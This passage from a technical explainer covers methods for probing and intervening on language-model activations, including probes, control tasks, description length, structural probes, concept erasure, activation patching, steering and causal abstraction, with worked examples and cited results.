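2. Collect texts that mention the cities, and label each text with the right country.
3. Run the model on every text, without training it any further, and record its activations.
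4. Choose a layer and a token position, which leaves one vector per text.
5. Fit the probe on some of the vectors and their labels.
6. Test the probe on the rest.

In a left-to-right model, the choice of token position matters a lot. If the tokenizer splits "Marseille" into "Mars" and "eille", the activation at "Mars" cannot depend on the second half, and a probe there may well decode information about the planet instead of the city. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) avoids this problem by using the last token of each name. For properties of a whole sentence, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses the full stop at the end, where earlier work had found information about the sentence's content. Averaging over all tokens is also common, but it obscures word order.

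Most researchers fit a separate probe at every layer. With 32 layers this gives 32 scores, and the highest will be partly luck. It is fairer to pick the layer on a validation set and then report that layer's score on the test data.

A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the activation, W has one row of weights per label, b has one constant per label, and p gives the probability of each label. Take a made-up activation h = (2, 1), weights (1, −1) for France and (−1, 1) for Norway, and b = 0. The scores are 1 and −1, and the softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Fitting the probe means adjusting W and b until the right labels get high probabilities on the training examples. If the property is a number, such as a latitude, the probe leaves out the softmax and predicts Wh + b itself.

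An MLP probe adds a nonlinear step, as in softmax(W₂σ(W₁h)), so it can combine the entries of h in ways that no weighted sum can. But even a linear probe that sorts activations of 4,096 numbers into 45 parts of speech has 184,320 weights, which is enough to memorise a lot.

### Keeping training and test data apart

Suppose the researcher puts 100 cities into ten sentence templates and assigns a random 80% of the 1,000 sentences to the training set. Every city in the test set will almost certainly appear in the training set too. The probe only has to identify the city and output the label it learned for that city, so it would do just as well if each city's label were chosen at random.

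Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, work out how far pure lookup can go when every word always has the same label. For a word from the training set, the lookup repeats the label it had there. For any other word it guesses the most common label. Its accuracy is

1 − u(1 − m)

where u is the share of test words that are missing from the training set and m is the share of the most common label. With u = 5% and m = 15%, this comes to 95.75%, even if somebody assigned the labels by rolling dice. The remedy is to split by city, so that all ten sentences about Marseille end up on the same side.

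A probe's accuracy can also mislead when its training and test data share templates. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained probes to recognise how two words are related, such as synonyms or opposites. They kept the words in the training and test data separate but used the same three templates in both, such as "A and B are connected". Averaged over the layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 0.72 with these templates, 0.47 with a new template, "A occurs with B", and 0.55 with the bare word pair. Random guessing among the five labels would give 0.20.

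The best single layer did much better, scoring 0.92 on the new template. So the probe at that layer had picked up something that did not depend on the wording. But a researcher who had tested only the original templates could not have known which layers would transfer.

### What it means for activations to contain information

When a probe passes on properly separated data, it is natural to say that the activations contain the information. This is true, but it is a weak claim. The model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure. Anyone who has the text can therefore compute the activations as well, and can make any guess that the activations allow. In the notation for information used earlier, with s for the text,

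I(Z;h) ≤ I(Z;s)

for any property Z. This is the data-processing inequality, which says that processing can lose information but never add any.

Pimentel and colleagues go further by assuming that different texts always produce different activations, which is plausible if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. One could then in principle recover the text from the activations, so BERT's activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. A file that stores the sentence as a list of character codes contains just as much, so the presence of this information doesn't show that BERT knows grammar.

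A trained model can change how hard the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus on ease of extraction and define it more rigorously, which their paper does not attempt.

The inequality is a weaker objection to probing when the probe decodes facts about the world. The name "Toulon" determines the city's coordinates, so the text formally contains them, but nobody can work them out from the name without some geographical knowledge. A probe can learn a fair amount of grammar from its labelled examples, but it can't learn where Toulon is from examples about other cities. If it places Toulon correctly, most of the knowledge must have come from the model, apart from whatever the probe could guess from the name's French spelling.

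### Simple probes or accurate ones

Many researchers prefer simple probes, on the grounds that a powerful one might learn the task by itself. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the opposite policy. If the aim is to measure how much information the activations carry about Z, the quantity to estimate is H(Z) − H(Z|h). Nobody can observe H(Z|h), the remaining uncertainty, but a probe's average loss in bits, H_q(Z|h), can never be smaller. This gives

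I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − H_q(Z|h)

and a better probe brings the estimate closer to the truth. For English parts of speech, H(Z) was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT left 0.23, so the activations carry at least 3.38 bits. A weaker probe that left 0.50 bits would have given 3.11, which is a worse estimate of the same quantity. On this view one should always use the most accurate probe available, and it makes no difference whether the probe "learned the task" or found it in the activations.

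The argument is sound for the quantity it concerns, but the same paper shows that for a perfect probe this quantity depends only on the language and not on the model. To learn about the model, we need to know whether the information is in a form that the model could easily use. The next attention heads and MLP layer begin by multiplying the vector by matrices, so they can extract a property in one step if a weighted sum can pick it out. A large MLP probe may perform a long computation that the model never does. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that simple probes can reveal how the information is structured.

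Their own results also show that it is hard to measure how much information activations contain without also measuring how easy it is to extract. As a baseline, they used fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. BERT's activations determine the word, so they can't contain less information than its fastText vector. But in Turkish, the estimate for BERT was 0.13 bits lower, because the probes learned less from BERT's activations with the data available. For questions about what a model knows, simple probes seem the better default, with a more powerful probe as a check when the simple ones fail.

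Zhang and McCoy obtain a probe without fitting it to labels in the usual way. They model an activation as a sum of pairs, each binding a filler (such as a word) to a role (such as subject). Suppose "actor" has the vector (2, 1), "chef" has (1, 3), and the roles of subject and object are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Binding multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role. Adding the two bound pairs for "the actor will see the chef" gives a matrix with the columns (2, 1) and (1, 3). Multiplying this matrix by the subject role, (1, 0), returns (2, 1), the vector for "actor". This operation is linear, so a good model of this kind already contains a linear probe.

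Researchers fitted models to the activations that simple sentences produce in three language models, including Qwen3-8B. The resulting probes performed about as well as ordinary ones, which is useful evidence about how the activations are organised. The method still needs some labels, because the researchers had to specify the subject, verb and object of each sentence when they fitted the models.

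### Controls

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a direct check on how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. For example, "dog" might always be tagged as a verb and "ran" as a preposition. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

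They used the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs rather than as a Transformer, and the 45 tags from a standard collection of parsed news text. The last column is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
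| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large MLP did almost as well when the tags were random, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about whether ELMo organises words by part of speech. Shrinking it to ten hidden units lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was the usual way to restrain probes, didn't raise selectivity.

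The large MLP also often mistakenly tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe usually got such words right. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP took separate signs that the word was plural and that it was part of a name, and combined them into a category that the activations did not mark. Pimentel and colleagues instead see the example as a reason to use an even better probe.

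They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, even though memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. To memorise a tag for "dog", the probe must first recognise "dog" from its vector, and some activations make this easier than others. Hewitt and Liang's figures support this. With the same linear probe, selectivity was 26.0 at ELMo's first layer and 31.4 at its second, where the word's identity was apparently harder to read. So selectivity is useful for comparing probes on the same activations but less reliable for comparing layers or models.

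An untrained network is another good control, because it passes on much of its input without having learned anything. Hewitt and Liang put untrained LSTM layers on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe got 96.3% on the real tags, against 97.2% and 96.6% for the two trained layers. Training therefore raised the probe's accuracy by less than one percentage point. It made a clear difference when the task was to find the word that each word depends on in the sentence, where the untrained version reached 79.9% and the first trained layer 89.7%.

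A probe on the raw input shows how much of the score needs no context, which was the purpose of the fastText baseline. For parts of speech, BERT gave better estimates than fastText in only five of eleven languages. Most words have one usual part of speech, so predicting it is a poor test of what a model does with a sentence. For the grammatical relation between two words, BERT gave better estimates in all eleven languages. In English, it left 0.45 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1.00 for fastText.

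### Counting the effort

Accuracy ignores how many examples a probe needed to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, built this into the measure itself. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block of labels without any help from a model, which costs log₂K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on this block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂p bits, so good predictions make it cheap. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the end. The total is

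L = t₁log₂K − Σ log₂p(y|h)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and the sum covers all later labels y, each with the probe trained on the blocks before it.

Suppose there are 100 labels with two options each, and Alice sends them in blocks of 10, 40 and 50. For an easy property, the probe gives the right label a probability of 0.9 after the first block, so the total is 10 + 90 × 0.152, or about 24 bits. For a hard property, the probe still gives each option a probability of 0.5 in the second block and reaches 0.9 only for the third, so the total is 10 + 40 + 50 × 0.152, or about 58 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the hard property takes more than twice as many bits.

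Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags, using an MLP with two hidden layers. Layer 0 is ELMo's word vector before the model adds any context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

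At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, probably because they depend only on the word, while the real tag of a word like "love" also depends on the sentence. The real tags still took far fewer bits to encode, since they follow patterns that a probe can learn from a few examples. The code lengths stayed stable across ten versions of the probe, so there was no need to search for a selective probe.

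Description length partly measures how easy a property is to extract, and it lets researchers use powerful probes while penalizing their complexity. But it measures how easily a particular kind of probe learns the property, which may differ from how easily the model's later layers can extract it.

### Parse trees in the distances between words

One of the best-known probing results concerns grammar. In a dependency tree, every word except one attaches to another word. In "The chef ran", "The" attaches to "chef" and "chef" to "ran", so "The" is one link away from "chef" and two from "ran". Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether distances between activations reflect these distances in the tree. Their probe is a single matrix B, fitted on sentences with known trees so that

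‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

A second matrix does the same for depth, so that ‖Bhᵢ‖² approximates how far word i is from the top of the tree.

Squaring the distances makes trees easy to fit. If "The" is at (0, 0), "chef" at (1, 0) and "ran" at (1, 1), the squared distances are 1 from "The" to "chef", 1 from "chef" to "ran" and 2 from "The" to "ran", exactly as in the tree. Each link gets its own direction, at right angles to the others. Without squaring, the distance from "The" to "ran" would be only 1.41 instead of 2.

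To recover the tree, one connects the words that lie closest together. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's introduction to the method, shows a sentence whose links, drawn this way, nearly match the tree a linguist would draw. The usual score is the share of correct links, ignoring their direction. Oliver's Notes, a set of explanatory pages, gives 79.8% for layer 7 of BERT-base and 82.5% for layer 15 of BERT-large. A 20-word sentence has 19 links, so a score of 82.5% means that about three are wrong.

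Many syntactic links in English join neighbouring words, so even a crude method gets many of them right. This makes the comparison with baselines important. Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines, and concluded that the two models' activations implicitly contain entire syntax trees.

Later work made the geometry look less special. A simple parser with the same parameterization as the structural probe, but trained with the usual objective for parsers, recovered more of the links from multilingual BERT in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 percentage points in English. The structural probe did better on the correlation between predicted and true distances. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) found the syntax in BERT easier to recover with a radial basis function kernel, a measure of similarity that falls off non-linearly with distance.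 The paper argues that self-attention roughly computes such a kernel. If so, a linear probe is not always the closest match to what the model's own components can read.

The finding that very simple tools can recover syntax trees from BERT has held up well. It is much less certain that BERT encodes the trees through squared distance, and neither claim shows that BERT runs anything like a parser.

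### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark probed for facts about the world rather than grammar. They ran the names of places and other entities through Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, sometimes with a short prompt before the name. At every layer, they recorded the activation for the last token of the name and fitted a linear probe to predict either latitude and longitude or a date.

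With n names and activations of length d, the activations form a matrix A with n rows and d columns, and the true values form a matrix Y. The probe's weights are

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

This is ridge regression, which minimises the total squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Activations have thousands of entries, and with fewer names than entries, a regression without the penalty can usually fit any targets exactly, even random ones. For example, suppose each activation has only one entry, and two activations of 1 and 2 have targets 2 and 4. The weight is then 10/(5 + λ), which is 2 without a penalty and 1 with λ = 5. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which checks how well each training example can be predicted from the others.

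"Language Models Represent Space and Time" states its conclusion in its title, but a successful probe supports the weaker claim that locations and dates can be decoded from a model's activations. This is still stronger evidence than a part-of-speech probe gives, because a regression can't have memorized the location of a place that wasn't in its training data. However, R², the usual score, can be high even when the probe recovers only rough locations.

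A probe can get a high R² when predicting cities' latitudes even if it can tell only which country each city is in. For example, the latitudes of six cities, rounded to whole degrees, are 43 for Marseille, 46 for Lyon, 49 for Paris, 60 for Oslo and Bergen, and 63 for Trondheim. A probe that predicts each country's average, 46 for France and 61 for Norway, cannot tell whether Marseille is north or south of Paris. Its squared errors add up to 24, compared with 361.5 for predicting the overall average of 53.5 every time, so its R² is 1 − 24/361.5, or 0.93.

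Two further checks are to compute the score within each country and to hold out whole countries for testing. A random split can put Marseille in the training set and Toulon in the test set, so the probe can place Toulon by its resemblance to Marseille. A probe trained on the plain word vectors would also show how much of the score comes from the names alone, since endings like "-ville" and "-heim" reveal a good deal about a town's location.

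Even decoding precise coordinates would not show whether they fit together into a map that the model uses. A linear probe could usually decode the current intersection from the Manhattan taxi model trained on shortest routes, but the model did badly on the compression test.

### Relations between words

Diera and Scherp used probes to detect relations between concepts, including opposites such as "hot" and "cold". In the middle layers of all three models they tested, the cosine similarity of activations (which compares the directions of two vectors) was nearly useless for telling synonyms from opposites.

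Linear probes did much better. For pairs of opposites, accuracy averaged over the layers was 0.65 in Pythia-70M, a small research model, and 0.91 in Llama 3.1 8B. Synonyms were harder, with accuracies of 0.46 and 0.72. The activations evidently contain more about a pair of words than how close their vectors are, which bears on the earlier objection that similarity between vectors contains too little information to capture meaning. However, some of the 0.91 may come from spelling, since many pairs of opposites look like "able" and "unable". A probe on the raw word vectors would help to separate the effect of spelling from that of meaning.

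Diera and Scherp's most informative check reverses the word order. A beagle is a kind of dog and not the reverse, so swapping the words should swap the label between "more specific" and "more general". In Llama 3.1, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for one of these relations (hypernymy) and from 0.89 to 0.65 for the other (hyponymy). They conclude that the model encodes direction asymmetrically.

That seems right, but 0.65 is also better than it sounds. A probe that ignored word order and got 89% of the original pairs right would give the same answers after the swap and get at most 11% right. The activations therefore seem to carry a good deal about which word is the more general one. (The comparison is somewhat rough, because the best layer often differed between the two orders.)

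### What the final scores reveal

Probes also work on a model's outputs, as long as the outputs include more than the chosen word. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) compared linear probes trained on activations with linear probes trained on logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before the softmax. They used three models that accept images, and generated questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word" for 2,400 computer-made scenes with three to ten objects. All versions of an image, including copies with added noise, were either all in the training set or all in the test set.

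The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The target is the object in the question, and the last column gives the average error in the number of other objects.

| Input to the probe | Target colour (8 options) | Target size (2 options) | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best inner layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Scores of "Yes" and "No" only | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| As many top scores as layers | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
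| 15 times as many | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| The same, with only the top 20 per answer visible | 0.48 | 0.67 | 1.55 |
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The two scores that decide the answer contain hardly any of this information, but a probe can decode the target's colour from a few dozen scores almost as well as from the best inner layer. Many of the questions mention the colour, however, so the probe may be picking it up from the question. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separately analysed attributes that the question did not mention. A probe could also decode these from the final scores, though less accurately than the attributes the question did mention.

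The row with 20 visible scores reflects what several companies show customers. Probes still beat the baseline in this setting, and as few as 100 queries were enough to train one that did better than chance. A company that hides its model's activations may therefore still reveal more than it intends.

The results also show why a successful probe doesn't establish that the model uses the decoded information. When the question is only whether the picture contains a sphere, probes can still decode the sphere's size and the number of cubes behind it right up to the last step, although neither is relevant. Each layer adds to the residual stream without clearing it, so information can remain until the end of the network without ever affecting the answer. Researchers need interventions to find out whether it affects the answer.

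## Changing activations to test whether the model uses the information

Researchers test whether a model uses the information in an activation by changing the activation partway through a run and comparing the output with that of an unchanged run. They can remove the information, replace it with the same kind of information from another text, or add a vector to the activation.

### Removing a property

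Suppose a linear probe has found a direction w that separates French cities from Norwegian ones. The simplest way to remove this information is to subtract the part of the activation h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w

For h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the dot product is 3 and ‖w‖² is 1, so h′ = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). This operation, called a projection, sets the first entry of every activation to zero, so the probe gives the same output for all of them.

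If the output doesn't change, the model may still use the country, because the activation may hold a second copy of it. Suppose the activation has a third entry that copies the first, so that h = (3, 4, 3), and the later layers read the copy. If the probe relies only on the first entry, then w = (1, 0, 0) and the projection gives (0, 4, 3). The answer stays the same because the copy is intact. A new probe trained on the altered activations would find the copy, and a second projection along (0, 0, 1) would leave (0, 4, 0).

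Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, repeated this step using iterative nullspace projection. This algorithm trains a linear classifier, projects out the directions the classifier uses, and trains another. It stops when the latest classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. They applied it to the last layer of BERT-base, whose activations have 768 entries, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

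| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
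| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The probes could decode where phrases start and end far better than chance, but removing this information did no damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage that removal caused. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation, but the results for the two phrase properties show that information can be decodable without being useful to later layers.

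There is good evidence that the model uses part-of-speech information. Removing the 264 directions that carried the 12 tags lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by about 4. The pattern of errors also supports this. In a version of the experiment that hid the word to be predicted, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. The model replaced words like "and" and "of" with words like "rotate" and "say", as one would expect if it had lost information about the hidden word's part of speech.

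The drop in accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1% is much weaker evidence that the model uses grammatical relations than it seems, because removing 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly the whole activation. Removing random directions did almost as much harm. When the word was hidden, random and targeted removal both left an accuracy of 4.67%, so by the paper's own standard that version gives no evidence of use. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step. This restored word accuracy after the removal of part-of-speech tags, but for grammatical relations accuracy reached only 73.8%, so the projections had evidently removed other information as well.

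The effect of removing a property also depends on the layer. When the word was hidden, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers hurt prediction more than removing them elsewhere, so the model may no longer use them by the last layer. Removing part of speech from one layer didn't always keep it out of the next. When the researchers removed it from one of the first seven layers in the version with visible words, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Later layers can presumably recover it from the remaining information, including information in a form that linear classifiers miss.

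Later methods remove less unrelated information. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) trains an eraser against a classifier to find a small subspace whose removal makes the classifier predict as poorly as possible. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a direct formula. It proves that a linear classifier can achieve no lower loss than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every label. If activations for French cities average (3, 4) and those for Norwegian cities average (−1, 4), it is enough to remove the difference between these averages. With k labels, at most k − 1 directions need to be removed, so 41 grammatical relations would require at most 40 directions instead of 738. However, this guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and the MLP layers of a Transformer are not linear.

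### Replacing an activation with one from another run

Removing a piece of information shows what the model does without it. Researchers can also replace the information with a specific false value, which is usually called activation patching. Harding's criterion of misrepresentation suggested this kind of experiment.

1. Run the model on a base text, "Marseille is in the country of", and record its output.
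2. Run it on a source text, "Oslo is in the country of", and save the activation at the last token of "Oslo" in a middle layer.
3. Run the base text again, but put the saved activation in place of the one at "Marseille".
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the source answer.

A convenient measure is the score of "France" minus the score of "Norway". Suppose this difference is 4 in the base run, −4 in the source run and −2 after patching. The patch moved the difference by 6 of the 8 points between the two runs, so its effect is 0.75.

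Copying the whole activation shows that something about Oslo matters at this layer, but not which thing, because the patch also brings over the city's size, its name and its language. Researchers can narrow this down by patching only the part along one direction:

h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base)·w/‖w‖²)w

With h_base = (3, 4), h_source = (−2, 1) and w = (1, 0), this gives (−2, 4), which has Oslo's value along w and Marseille's value along the other axis. As a control, the source activation can come from Lyon instead of Oslo. If w encodes the country, the model should still answer "France".

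Patching inserts only values that the model computed on some real text. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) mentions this as a defining feature of the method. Setting an activation to zero may instead give it a value that the model would not compute on any text. Patching only part of an activation may also create a combination of values that would not occur on any text.

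### Adding a vector

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activation, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

A common way to get v is to subtract the average activation for one kind of text from the average for another. The vector is added to the residual stream, just like the output of an attention head or MLP layer.

Starting from h = (3, 4), adding αv with v = (−1, 0) and α = 5 gives (−2, 4), the same activation as the patch above. With α = 20, the result is (−17, 4). If the first entry normally ranges from −5 to 5, the later layers have never received such an input, so a change in the answer is weak evidence of how they normally work. It therefore helps to report the effect at several strengths and compare the resulting activations with the range that real texts produce.

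### What the three kinds of change can show

If removing a property hurts the output more than a matched control does, the model needed something in the removed directions. Little or no damage is harder to interpret, because the model may have a copy of the information elsewhere.

Patching can test either necessity or sufficiency, depending on which run receives the patch. Suppose two activations each encode the country, and the later layers need only one of them. Putting a wrong value into either one leaves the answer correct, so neither is necessary on its own. But if both start out wrong, correcting either one restores the answer, so each is sufficient. If the later layers need both, a wrong value in either one makes the answer wrong, and correcting only one of two wrong values doesn't restore it. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could easily misinterpret how the model works.

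Steering shows that moving an activation along a direction is enough to change the output, but ordinary inputs may never move it that way. A steering result therefore needs support from a probe or a patching experiment before it counts as evidence about what the model normally uses.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

The same swaps can test a hypothesis about a whole computation. In causal abstraction, a researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables, assigns each variable to a part of the network, and makes matching swaps in both, replacing values from one input with values from another. If the network carries out the algorithm, their outputs should match after every swap. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language that should help researchers avoid plausible explanations unconnected to a model's internal workings.

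Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a task from animal psychology. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if the two objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm first computes L, whether the first pair matches, and R, whether the second pair matches. It then answers yes if L equals R.

A small network built by hand can carry this out. Let the inputs x₁ to x₄ each be 0 or 1. Two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Their sum, a, is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. Two more neurons do the same for the second pair, with the sum b. The output is

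ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

and zero means yes. For the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), a = 0 and b = 1, so the output is 0.01, which means no. For the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first two neurons have the values 1 and 0. Copying these into the base run makes a = 1 and b = 1, and the output becomes ReLU(−1.98) = 0, which means yes. The algorithm gives the same result, because changing L from true to false makes it equal to R. The share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is called interchange intervention accuracy.

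Trained networks are less tidy. In one that had learned this task, an earlier study found no set of neurons that matched L or R, but found a match after rotating the activations. A rotation describes the activations using new axes, without changing any lengths or angles. Distributed alignment search is the method used to find this rotation. It rotates the base and source activations, replaces some of the base's new entries with the source's, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's.

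The search trains the mapping on the right answers, much as researchers train a probe on labels. The mapping might therefore learn to do the task itself, which is also a worry with powerful probes.

### Mappings that fit an algorithm to anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) confirm this worry in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proving that if the mapping is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be fitted to any network that solves the task. The proof needs a few further assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output. Roughly, an unrestricted mapping can recover both inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and set the activations to values that make the network give that answer.

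In experiments that used small reversible neural networks as mappings, flexible mappings succeeded even with networks that could not do the task. On the task with two pairs, the most flexible mapping reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a network with random weights.

A second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, this algorithm fitted randomly initialised Pythia models with 100% accuracy at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, so a perfect score under a flexible mapping does not show that a network has learned anything.

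Restricting the mapping to rotations makes the test much more informative. For the largest Pythia model, the score with a rotation rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to 100% only at the end of training, while an eight-layer flexible mapping scored nearly 100% throughout training. Testing on new inputs also helps. The flexible mapping failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training.

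Neither restriction settles the matter. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings, and some networks may store information in ways that no rotation can separate. A rotation also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task.

Geiger and colleagues accept that even an unrestricted mapping shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because researchers can use the mapping to control the network. But they deny that every such mapping explains the network's behaviour. If a child solves the task by computing L and R, we can predict that the child will also manage with arrows once it can tell up from down. A mapping tailored to observed examples does not support such a prediction. They also cite evidence that variables located with linear mappings help predict how language models behave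 on new variants of a task. Predicting behaviour on new cases is a good standard, because a mapping that merely fits the examples can fail it.

### Patches that open an unused pathway

Even a patch along a single direction can mislead. Suppose the activations are (1, 0, 1) for French cities and (−1, 0, −1) for Norwegian ones. Later layers compute a score of 2 × (second entry) + (third entry) and output "France" if it is positive and "Norway" if it is negative. In ordinary runs, the third entry alone determines the answer. Later layers don't use the first entry, and the second could affect the answer but is always zero.

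Suppose we now patch from a Norwegian city to a French one along w = (1, 1, 0). The difference between the activations is (−2, 0, −2), its dot product with w is −2, and ‖w‖² is 2, so the patch adds −1 × (1, 1, 0) and the result is (0, −1, 1). The score is −2 + 1 = −1, exactly that of a Norwegian city, although w has no part in how the network normally answers. The patch works because it uses the country information in the first entry, which doesn't affect the score, to change the second entry, which does affect the score but is normally zero.

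Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They argue that such a patch is unfaithful to the model because it depends on directions that have no effect on the output. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reply that this dependence is not in itself a defect, because an earlier layer may write a genuine variable along a direction that later layers read only in part. Splitting that direction into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't would then make it look just like an illusion.

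The reply shows that a direction isn't spurious merely because part of it has no effect on later layers. The example above has the further problem that the part with an effect never varies in ordinary runs. Researchers can check for this by measuring how much each part of a patched direction varies across normal texts.

That check doesn't catch every false success. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found cases in which both parts can be active in normal runs but are unrelated. They tried to make the gender of a sentence's subject control the number of its verb, so that "man" would lead to "is" and "woman" to "are", although English has no such rule. The swap worked when they used a mapping that rotated the activations of Pythia-1B and then applied a further linear transformation to just two dimensions. The mapping had connected a direction that separates men from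 women to another that makes plural verbs more likely. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, but the paper proves that they can also produce such features under stricter conditions.

Carrying in addition is a less artificial case. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might compute a variable for the carried 1. If so, swapping in the value from 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using the rotation plus linear transformation, researchers found a dimension that had this effect across many sums when swapped. But when they removed the two dimensions that the transformation used, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before and an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. They could also train mappings that used the same information about carrying to shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which no normal addition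 procedure would do.

So being able to change the answer by editing activations is not good evidence that the model carries the one in this way. The removal test isn't conclusive either, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, and the model may represent the carried one somewhere else or in a non-linear form.

The 2026 paper also suggests looking at where ordinary inputs lie. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively. In the false cases, the inputs differed along one diagonal and the output changed along the other, so ordinary differences between inputs had little effect on the output.

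### Where a fact is and where an edit works

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) treats interpretability as first finding the components responsible for a behaviour and then changing them. For facts, this suggests finding the layer that stores "Marseille is in France" and editing it if the fact needs to change.

A well-known way to find the layer is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They run a prompt normally, then run it again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. In further runs they keep the noise but restore one activation at a time from the normal run. If the probability of "France" is 0.8 normally, 0.1 with noise and 0.5 after restoring the last token of "Marseille" at a middle layer, restoring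 that activation has recovered 0.4 of the 0.7 lost. Meng and colleagues found especially large effects in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, and developed a method for rewriting facts by changing the weights of one such layer.

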